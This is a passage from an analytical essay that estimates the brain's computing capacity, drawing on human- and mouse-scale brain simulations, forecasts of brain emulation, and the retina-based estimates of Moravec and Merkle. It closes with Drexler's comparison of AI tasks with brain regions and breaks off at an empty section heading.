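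| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds of computing per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer run, about 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | About 32 |
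| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The figures for the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which also describes the first simulation in the table with as many neurons as a human brain. A simulation's speed depends partly on how often its neurons fire, because each spike has to reach thousands of synapses. The range of 65 to 119 for the Digital Twin Brain reflects different firing rates. An earlier model of a cat's visual cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, ran 643 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate.

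The newest human-scale run, from September 2026, is described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It used most of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The researchers report close to 50 minutes of computing time for the main phase but not how much brain time it covered, so the run's speed can't be compared with real time. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes work at a similar scale at the Jülich Research Centre. Researchers there showed that a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER, then the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer.

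All these machines spend most of their time waiting, so they run far below their peak speeds. The nodes that Feng and colleagues used have a combined double-precision peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the program achieved about 1 percent of it. The mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 2 percent of the peak for its share of Fugaku.

Part of the reason is that the messages are small. In the LineShine run they averaged 357 bytes, but network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending the messages one by one would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled spikes travelling in the same direction and used the natural delay before a spike arrives to send it while other calculations were running. This made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as one using standard communication routines. Memory remains the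 bottleneck even after a spike has reached the right processor.

Communication and memory can limit the size of a simulation as well as its speed. According to Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026), Bruno Golosio and colleagues concluded that the whole Leonardo Booster, a supercomputer with 3,456 nodes, could simulate about 3.5 × 10^13 randomly wired connections, or roughly 10 percent of the number in the human cortex. With AI Impacts' lower count of 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, it would be 25 percent.

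### Scaling the mouse cortex to a human brain

The Fugaku run provides the best test of the roadmap's processing figures because it reports both its speed and its arithmetic. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives the slowdown as about 32. If that applies to the same run as the estimated FLOP/s, the calculation for a human brain in real time is:

7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per second of mouse-cortex time

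2.3 × 10^17 ÷ 9 million neurons = 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

2.6 × 10^10 × 86 billion neurons = 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Scaling by synapses instead gives nearly the same answer. A human brain with 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses has about 7,000 to 12,000 times as many as the mouse model, so the scaled estimate is 1.6 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is closer to the corrected level 5 figure of 10^21 than to the printed 10^22, so the mouse simulation supports the correction.

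This is good evidence that the roadmap counted the operations about right for this type of model. Both calculations assume that such a model is detailed enough, so they aren't evidence that it is. The scaling is also rough, because the brain's many granule cells would need less computing than a mouse's cortical neurons, while human cortical neurons are larger than a mouse's and would need more.

The hardware would be much harder to buy than the figure of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s suggests. To emulate a human brain in real time while running at 2 percent of its peak speed, a machine would need a peak of about 10^23 FLOP/s, equal to about 280,000 Fugakus. If the commodity trend continues, $1 billion will buy that much in about 2055, thirteen years after it buys 10^21 FLOP/s. This assumes that a larger machine would be as efficient, which is optimistic because links between chips have improved slowly.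 Better software or purpose-built chips could bring the date forward.

The Digital Twin Brain gives a rough idea of the hardware needed for the simpler neuron models. Running it in real time would take about 0.9 to 1.7 million GPUs of the kind it used, if its speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs. It has only 47.8 trillion synapses, at most about a quarter of the number in AI Impacts' estimate.

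### A network the size of a brain

None of these simulations emulates anyone's brain. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. They had no map of the connections between individual neurons, so their program assigned these at random and drew the synaptic weights and delays from normal distributions. A different random seed would produce a different simulated brain that fits the MRI data equally well. The simulation could not preserve any of the scanned person's memories or skills, because MRI did not measure whatever is stored in particular synapses.

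The simulated synapses also never change, because Feng and colleagues left out learning. They thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. To check the model's behaviour, they present the firing of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. Their activity was steady in the normal version and more irregular in one meant to represent epilepsy. The researchers acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't match the signals in brain scans, and hope better models of blood flow will help fix this.

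Random, fixed wiring also makes the computing easier. Like Izhikevich's simulation, CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating its synapses instead of storing them. It does this from a random seed when they are needed to process a spike. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. An emulation could not use this method, because a real person's synapses can't be regenerated from a seed and would have to be stored individually. If the synapses also changed with experience, the program would have to write their new values back to memory.

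The mouse cortex model has a better biological basis. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that its 86 connected regions were built with data on cell types and connections from two databases at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle. But the model is a composite rather than a copy of one animal's cortex, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it only in a resting state. Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex professor whom Tangermann quotes, likewise says that scientists can make brain-sized simulations but not simulations of the brain.

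### Newer estimates and forecasts

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* replaces the roadmap's levels with two worked cases. The simpler case has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex case has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that weaken or recover depending on recent use. Neither case includes long-term learning, so neither kind of emulation could form new memories. Both also omit glia and the chemicals that diffuse through whole brain regions.

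On these assumptions, a single modern GPU could run the brain of a roundworm or a fruit fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a human brain would need a cluster comparable to Colossus. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce these requirements by several orders of magnitude, though few GPU programs can do this yet.

The estimate that a small cluster could simulate a mouse brain is hard to reconcile with the mouse cortex simulation that took nearly all of Fugaku and still ran 32 times slower than real time. Most of the gap comes from the difference between theoretical and achieved speeds. The 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed to simulate the mouse cortex in real time is the theoretical peak of about 230 H100 chips. If the chips achieved only 2 percent of their peak, as Fugaku did, the simulation would take nearly 12,000 of them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report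 2025* warns that its figures cover only the core equations, and that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits for mammal-sized simulations.

Forecasts of when emulation will arrive depend on more than hardware. In Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The model draws its uncertain inputs at random in each of 100,000 scenarios and counts the outcomes. The date when the hardware is ready depends on the emulation's level of detail, centred near level 5, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the future course of computing prices, which eventually level off. Serious work on scanning a whole brain begins within 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience needed to turn the scan into a working model starts at the same time,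 but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In half of the scenarios where emulation arrives, it does so before 2064. The middle half of the arrival dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never become powerful enough.

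Sandberg also ran the model with a different set of historical computing prices. The median date moved only to 2059, but neuroscience now came last in 51 percent of cases and hardware in 32 percent. However, 51 percent of all scenarios in this version never reached emulation because the hardware stopped improving too soon. If the percentages for what came last cover only the successful scenarios, and the failures are counted as hardware-limited, hardware is the limit in about two-thirds of all scenarios in both versions. Sandberg advises treating the predictions with great caution, since most of the inputs are his own guesses. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle.

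Some people expect emulation much sooner. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Maximilian Schons, a lead author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, is more cautious and finds it "genuinely plausible" that human-scale emulation will happen within his lifetime.

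### Computing power or brain data

The clearest evidence that data limits brain emulation more than computing power does today comes from small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and a known wiring diagram, and a simulation of its brain would fit easily on one GPU. Yet researchers have not emulated it, and their models reproduce only specific behaviours. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites an analysis which found that a highly predictive model of the worm, learned purely from recordings, would need almost ten times as much data as exists. The fruit fly has several complete wiring diagrams, but models of its brain also reproduce only some known circuit activity.

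A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but usually not how strongly, or which chemical receptors they use. Recordings can fill in some of this, but no method has captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even good recordings may not be enough, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To tell those settings apart, researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and watch how the others respond, which they can't do for every neuron in a human brain. A scan could reveal some of what recordings cannot. In the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength.

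The scan is still far off. Software traces neurons through the images, but people have to correct its mistakes. Correcting the tracing of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a large cell with a long and finely branched axon, takes about 40 hours and costs around $400. In the best-known sample of mouse cortex, a cubic millimetre with about 100,000 neurons, proofreaders have fully checked about 2 percent. At $400 each, checking the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $34 trillion. A 2025 system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster. If that held for human tissue and costs fell in proportion, the total would still be about $400 billion, thousands of times McIntyre's figure for the scan. Granule cells would be cheaper to check than pyramidal neurons, but probably not by enough to close that gap.

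Lack of brain data therefore limits emulation more than lack of computing power at present, as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also concludes. With a complete scan of a human brain and the right parameters for its neurons, existing supercomputers could probably run a level 4 emulation, although much slower than real time. Even with this data, a level 5 emulation of a human brain in real time would need a machine hundreds of thousands of times larger than Fugaku.

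## Moravec's scaling from the retina

Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance without modelling any neurons. He counted the instructions that programs used to do the job of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled up by size to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

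### The calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) describes the retina as having about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to differences in light within one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points or between one moment and the next. Moravec therefore treats the retina's output as a million edge or motion detections, repeated about ten times a second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart.

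To detect an edge, a program can compare the brightness at the centre of a patch with the brightness around it, by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results. For a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, this takes 49 multiplications and 48 additions, close to the 100 instructions per detection that Moravec gives for robot vision programs. The full calculation is:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second for the retina

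10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second for the brain

Moravec gets the factor of 100,000 by dividing the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, by the retina's. He gives his results in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so his estimate for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, appears as 10^8 MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. Counting each instruction as one FLOP gives 10^14 FLOP/s, which is probably a little high because some instructions only move data.

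The estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and even Izhikevich's two-variable neuron model needs 13,000 FLOP/s. Moravec had in mind "very efficient programs" that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time without simulating individual cells.

Moravec offers two checks on the result, but neither is strong. The first is Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but gives no separate evidence for that fraction. If it were 1/1,000, the match would imply 3 × 10^15 instructions per second for a brain.

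The second check is memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would hold 10^8 megabytes, which is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. But Moravec himself says this ratio arises because people buy computers that respond at a human pace, and he lists exceptions such as video processors and time-lapse cameras.

### Why he chose the retina

The retina was one of the few neural structures whose function seemed well understood, and programmers had written software for similar operations. The comparison also required both the software and the tissue to be reasonably efficient. Inefficient software would make the estimate for the brain too high, while a retina that computed less per cubic millimetre than other brain tissue would make it too low.

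Moravec had some reason to think that both the vision programs and the retina were efficient. Early vision programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS, where only carefully hand-written code gave good results. He argued for the retina's efficiency in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the journal's collection of responses to his article. Vision matters a great deal to survival, and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have fitted more computing into it than into average neural tissue, in which case 10^14 would be an overestimate. But he conceded that the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, might have evolved better designs, which would make 10^14 an underestimate. He called the retina atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computational equivalent for one.

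### Merkle's version

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had published a similar calculation nine years earlier, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), alongside a separate estimate from the brain's energy use. He counted "analog adds", additions of two continuous quantities, which are roughly equivalent to one FLOP each:

100 additions × 100 times per second × 10^6 ganglion cells = 10^10 per second for the retina

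10^10 × 100 to 10,000 = 10^12 to 10^14 per second for the brain

Merkle scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume. His range is wide because his textbook source gave 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the brain, compared with 10^8 for the retina. With the newer count of 86 billion neurons, the scaling factor is 860 and the result is 8.6 × 10^12.

Merkle cites Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and thanks Moravec for comments, so the two estimates are only partly independent. Merkle got the number of additions and the rate from another computer vision researcher, Tom Binford, which gives some separate support for the figure of 100 operations per detection. The agreement between the final results is less impressive, because Merkle's rate is ten times Moravec's and his scaling factor is at least ten times smaller, so the differences tend to cancel. If he had used Moravec's factor of 100,000,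 his answer would have been 10^15.

### What else the retina does

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists other functions, including anticipating the path of a moving object, responding when an expected flash in a regular series fails to appear, and adapting to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. Ganglion cells are also more varied than Moravec's description suggests. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites counts of 23 to 32 types in macaques and at least 32 in mice.

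Neuroscientists have tested a model of these cells that is close to Moravec's edge detector. The model takes one weighted sum of the pixels and applies a threshold. According to Virgili and Marre, such models can work well for simple artificial images but fail on natural scenes. Researchers often model responses to still photographs with two stages of filtering, and moving scenes seem to need at least three. Deep neural networks, which have many such stages, have been the most successful. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh and colleagues (2017) report that a network predicted responses to natural scenes almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allows.

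Carlsmith worked out how much computation two later networks need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained the first in 2019 on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one ganglion cell's activity for one second. The first layer, which processes the image, uses most of this, so predicting more cells takes little extra computation. Carlsmith divides the total among 2,500 cells, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for a human retina's million cells. But a typical experiment records only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by ten instead of 2,500 would raise the estimate for the retina to 2 × 10^15. Carlsmith says he has no clear way to choose how many cells to divide by.

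In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained the second network on primate cells, and it captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain. It uses about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond time step, or 10^8 FLOP/s. If every ganglion cell needed its own copy, the whole retina would take 10^14 FLOP/s.

These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. He allows each ganglion cell 100 instructions, ten times a second. The primate network uses 1,000 times as many operations per step and takes 120 times as many steps a second. Most of those extra steps may be unnecessary for seeing. People can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, which would justify only a fivefold increase over Moravec's rate. Most of the operations in each step come from sending all 961 pixels of the input patch to each of 50 units, and it isn't clear that an accurate model needs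 so many.

The networks also have a harder task than Moravec's programs, because they predict a cell's spikes and not just whether an edge is present. Nobody knows how accurate those predictions must be for normal vision. A working artificial retina would provide a direct test, but current implants work poorly. Markus Meister, a retina researcher, told Carlsmith that the obstacle is connecting the device to the optic nerve, not the computation.

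Even a network that predicts spikes well may work very differently from a retina. Virgili and Marre describe one that reproduced the response to a missing flash. Its structure suggested that the response came from several types of bipolar cell converging on one ganglion cell, but later work found that the key component was an inhibitory amacrine cell. They also report that other kinds of model sometimes predict responses about as well as deep networks do. The two networks' FLOP counts are therefore poor evidence of the minimum computation a retina needs. Nor do they quite establish how much is enough, since both networks were trained on a narrow range of small black-and-white images and neither includes adaptation to changing light.

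The computing power needed to match the retina is probably closer to Moravec's figure than to the networks'. Sarpeshkar estimated at least 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina by counting one multiplication at each of its roughly one billion synapses about 12 times a second. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 also needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, half of what the salamander network uses, although each picture contains 60 times as many values as the salamander network's 50 × 50 input. Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions that Moravec left out raised the requirement by four or five orders of magnitude. Updating Moravec's detections 50 times a second and allowing ten times as many instructions for each would give 5 × 10^10 instructions per second.

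### Choosing a scaling factor

Moravec's factor of 100,000 is doubtful even as a ratio of brain volume to retina volume. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the ratio at least 30,000. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he says the retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and gives a ratio of 75,000. But Sarpeshkar puts the retina's area at 25 square centimetres and its weight at 0.4 grams, for a ratio of about 4,000. Moravec may have left out the light-sensitive cells, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference in weight. With Sarpeshkar's figure, Moravec's method gives only 4 × 10^12 instructions per second for the brain.

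Carlsmith applies several scaling factors to all three estimates for the retina:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
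| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Sandberg argued in the 1998 commentary that differences in tissue structure make volumes impossible to compare, so the scaling should use neuron counts. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his ratios lower the estimate, from 10^14 to between 10^12 and 10^13.

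Moravec replied that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice as large, so evolution should maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. This is a good objection to counting neurons. The retina has about ten synapses per neuron, while the brain as a whole has 1,000 to 10,000, and a cell with more inputs presumably does more computing. Moravec's own figures imply ten instructions per second for a retinal neuron and 1,000 for an average brain neuron.

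Counting synapses takes this difference into account. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina to AI Impacts' total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses in the brain gives about as many instructions per second as there are synapses, two or three times his published answer. This may overstate the brain's needs, because retinal synapses may be more active than the average synapse in the brain and so each account for more computing. Some neurons in early sensory systems release chemical signals continuously, whereas a typical synapse elsewhere in the brain receives a spike about once a second or less.

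Scaling by energy use would account for differences in activity between the retina and the brain, but Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's power consumption from its weight. The energy ratio therefore depends on the same disputed measurement as the mass ratio and is not an independent check on it.

### Retina and cortex

Any scaling factor assumes that the retina and the rest of the brain do similar amounts of computing per unit. Sandberg doubted this because the retina has to be a flat sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same volume. The cortex also has more connections, and many of its signals travel in loops, while those in the retina mostly travel in one direction. Loops alone needn't increase the computing a model requires, because updating a connection takes the same number of operations whichever way it points. The additional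 connections would require more computing, but scaling by the number of synapses already accounts for them.

The retina probably also learns less than the rest of the brain. Carlsmith considers the computation needed for learning one of the largest uncertainties in his own estimates, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Learning could add little, since the standard training method for neural networks roughly doubles the computation of a network with fixed weights.

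Other researchers think the retina is a reasonable sample of brain tissue, or even an unusually active one. Meister told Carlsmith that the retina isn't particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. Drexler, who uses Moravec's figure to check his own, presumes that typical brain tissue is less active per unit of volume than a working retina.

The estimates in the table span eight orders of magnitude, from 10^12 to 10^20. Three of these come from the choice of scaling factor, and the other five from uncertainty about how much computation the retina does. Carlsmith treats the high figures from the neural networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he gets by counting neural signals. Researchers could narrow the uncertainty about the retina by training progressively smaller networks on the same retinal recordings and finding the size at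 which their predictions get worse.

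## Drexler's comparison of AI tasks with brain regions

By the late 2010s, machines could label photographs, transcribe speech and translate text, so the functional method no longer had to start from the retina. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) compared the computing power these systems use with the share of a human brain that the same tasks might occupy. He concluded that a 1 PFLOP/s machine, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

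The estimate is in Section 40, the last section of a report about what Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent pursuing its own goals that earlier writers often pictured. Each service would do a limited kind of task, and some would develop new services. A collection that could produce a service for any new task would amount to general intelligence without being a single agent. Hardware capacity limits how much work the services can do. Software as competent as a person would have a limited effect if a machine running it took a month to do a person's daily work. But if hardware had already surpassed the brain's computing capacity when such software appeared, machines could work at many times human speed from the start. Drexler calls this situation "hardware overhang".

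### A ratio of ratios

Drexler takes a task that a machine does about as well as a person and finds how many FLOP/s the machine needs to do it at a human pace, such as ten images a second. He then divides this by 10^15 FLOP/s to get the machine fraction, f_PFLOP, which is the share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine that the task would use.

The brain fraction, f_INA, is the corresponding share of a brain. INA is short for "immediate neural activity", Drexler's informal measure of the activity that a brain could apply to a task at a given moment. It leaves out the formation of long-term memories. The brain fraction is the activity that a neural system would need to do the machine's task, divided by the activity of the whole brain at that moment. Dividing one fraction by the other gives the capacity ratio:

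R = f_INA / f_PFLOP

Suppose a task would use 1 percent of a brain and 0.01 percent of the machine. The brain has room for 100 copies of the task and the machine has room for 10,000, so R is 100. Any value above 1 means that the machine exceeds the brain. An R of 100 therefore means that 0.01 PFLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, not that 100 PFLOP/s would be needed.

Estimates like Kurzweil's have to assume how many operations a spike at a synapse is equivalent to. Drexler considers this dubious, because synapses firing and logic operations are radically different. His method instead uses two ratios, one between two amounts of machine computing and one between two amounts of neural activity. Both ratios are pure numbers, and he treats the brain and the software as black boxes.

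The method does need an assumption of its own, which is easier to see after some algebra. The brain's implied capacity is 10^15 / R, and writing out R gives:

brain's capacity = FLOP/s for the task ÷ f_INA

The reference machine cancels out, so Drexler's estimate uses the same kind of scaling as Moravec's, with a judgment about the cortex instead of the ratio of brain volume to retina volume. Drexler doesn't have to say how much machine computing a spike corresponds to, but he must assume that a unit of neural activity corresponds to about the same amount everywhere in the brain.

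### Three tasks

The first case is Inception, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Drexler estimates that it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. The visual cortex makes up more than 10 percent of the brain, and he supposes that equivalent work would need about 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 10^-3 of the brain.

For speech, Drexler uses Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system that transcribes English and Mandarin with accuracy close to a person's or better. He estimates that it uses 10^9 FLOP/s per speaker. The areas for hearing and language probably occupy more than 1 percent of the brain, and he assumes that the task would need a tenth of them, which again gives 10^-3 of the brain.

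The third case is Google's neural translation system, which uses 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. Drexler finds it plausible that when a person translates a text, as much as 1 percent of the brain's activity at the time goes to vocabulary, syntax and idiom, not counting any deeper understanding of the text. He doesn't tie this task to a particular brain region.

| Task | FLOP/s | Machine fraction | Brain fraction | R | Brain's implied FLOP/s | Brain fraction at which R = 1 |
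|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 | 10^-5 |
| Speech recognition | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 | 10^-6 |
| Translation | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 | 10^-4 |

These figures are low enough that one high-end gaming GPU of 2017, which Drexler puts at about 10^13 FLOP/s, would have had the capacity of between one and ten brains. His stated conclusion is more cautious than his cases, since he claims only that R is about 10 or more, which puts the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

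The last column gives the brain fraction at which the machine and the brain would be equal. If the true fractions were smaller than these, Drexler's conclusion would be wrong. In a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, these fractions correspond to 15 cubic millimetres of tissue for image classification, 1.5 for speech recognition and 150 for translation. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, so a patch of human cortex with perhaps that many would have to transcribe speech as well as Deep Speech 2 does. Drexler's main argument is that rejecting his conclusion means believing that a range of substantial tasks take up such tiny parts of the brain.

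### Checking the machine costs

Drexler rounds his estimates of the computation each task needs "vigorously", and it isn't clear from his figures what he counted as an operation. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. Some researchers count this multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Chip makers count it as two, including in the 960 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Nvidia advertised for Drexler's reference machine. If the task estimates count it as one, the fraction of the machine each task appears to need will be half what it should be.

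Szegedy and colleagues designed Inception to use about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, or 3 × 10^9 FLOP if each multiply-add counts as two. Classifying ten images a second would then take 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, three times Drexler's figure, which lowers R from 100 to about 33. For ResNet-152, a bigger network, Carlsmith gives 10^10 FLOP per image. Ten images a second would then take 10^11 FLOP/s, and R would be 10.

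The speech figure looks too low by more than that. Baidu tested versions of Deep Speech 2 with up to about 100 million weights. A network of this type uses nearly every weight once per time step and processes roughly 25 to 50 steps per second of speech. At two FLOP per weight, the largest version needs 5 × 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s, which makes R between 100 and 200 instead of 1,000.

Drexler's translation comparison seems to credit the brain with too much computing power. Shazeer and colleagues, whose 2017 paper he cites on another point, list Google's system at 214 million multiply-adds per time step. A sentence of 30 word fragments would then take about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP, or a few times more if the program compares several candidate translations. That would put R in the hundreds.

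None of these corrections changes the conclusion. They reduce the highest value of R and raise one of the lower ones, but even with ResNet-152 the 1 PFLOP/s machine has ten times the brain's capacity. The uncertainty about the brain fractions is much larger than the effect of these corrections.

### How much of the brain each task needs

Nobody has measured a brain fraction, and it would be hard to decide what to measure because, as Drexler acknowledges, no part of the brain does exactly what these systems do. Networks like Inception closely parallel human vision in how they extract features from an image, but they resemble it less at higher levels of processing. People also see a wider field at a different resolution and frame rate. Even the early stages of human vision receive feedback from later ones, along with information about context and attention, so it is unclear how much of their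 activity to count as feature extraction.

Drexler answers that the fractions are uncertain but bounded. In this passage he puts the visual cortex at about 20 percent of the brain, and says it would be hard to argue for a fraction above 0.1 or below 0.001 for the kind of early visual processing these networks do. He invites readers to choose their own values using their knowledge of neuroscience, introspection and personal judgment. His image case uses 10^-3, the bottom of that range, and the top would give an R of 10,000.

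Drexler's lower bound is less secure than he suggests. If Inception's 10^10 FLOP/s is equivalent to 1 percent of the visual cortex, the whole visual cortex is equivalent to 10^12 FLOP/s. Inception takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, roughly a seventh of the number of fibres in the optic nerve, and is assumed to process 10 images a second, whereas people can detect 50 flashes a second. Matching both would multiply the computation required by about 35, from the corrected figure of 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s to about 10^12. That equals the estimate for the entire visual cortex, leaving no computing power for judging depth, following moving objects, directing attention or working out what is happening in a scene.

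This calculation may be unfair to Drexler, since a person probably doesn't classify everything in view 50 times a second. But even if it is right, and the visual cortex does ten times as much computing as an enlarged Inception, the brain would be equivalent to about 10^14 FLOP/s and R would still be 10. For R to fall to 1, the visual cortex would have to do a hundred times as much computing as the enlarged Inception. That is possible, and it sounds much less absurd than the claim that 15 cubic millimetres of brain could classify photographs.

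Carlsmith has similar doubts. He gives functional estimates less weight than his count of neural signalling, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex does and how many FLOP/s it would take to replicate its functions in full. But he accepts estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. For image classification at 10^10 FLOP/s to imply more than 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the matching region would have to be less than 10^-7 of the brain, or about 0.15 cubic millimetres of tissue. Drexler's fractions would then be wrong by a factor of 10,000, which is much harder to believe than a factor of 100.

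Drexler thinks his fractions are too small in one respect. He derives the first two from the volume of cortex, which treats every part of the brain as equally active all the time. Brain scans can locate the areas involved in a task because those areas become more active, so a region's share of the brain's activity while it is working should be larger than its share of the volume. He compares this to mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of their many parts and can therefore be made 100 to 1,000 times larger with little increase in computation. If the brain is organised in this way, a task could account for a much larger share of its activity than the size of the region suggests. Drexler doesn't estimate this effect or include it in his numbers.

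He is also reassured that his cases, including Moravec's, all give values of R between 10 and 1,000. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the brain fractions independently, but Drexler chose all three himself, to the nearest power of ten. A mistake about how much of a region's work these networks do would also affect all three in the same direction. Still, the three systems process very different kinds of input, and a sceptic has to explain each result. For the sceptic to be right, the fractions would have to be too large by factors of 100, 1,000 and 100 using Drexler's compute figures. With the corrected figures, the first two factors fall to about 30 and at most 200.

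### The check against Moravec

Drexler uses Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second to make a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about the cortex. Treating an instruction as one FLOP, he converts the estimate to an R of about 10. He then argues that a typical piece of brain is less active than a working retina, and that a reasonable adjustment for this would raise R above 100.

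The adjustment assumes that average brain tissue is at least ten times less active than the retina, but Drexler gives no measurement to support this. Other corrections to Moravec's figure are as large, and they don't all raise R. Using Sarpeshkar's heavier retina would raise R to 250 without any adjustment for activity, while allowing 5 × 10^10 instructions per second for the retina's work would lower it to 0.2. The retina comparison is therefore compatible with Drexler's conclusion but is only weak evidence for it.

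### From three tasks to a whole brain

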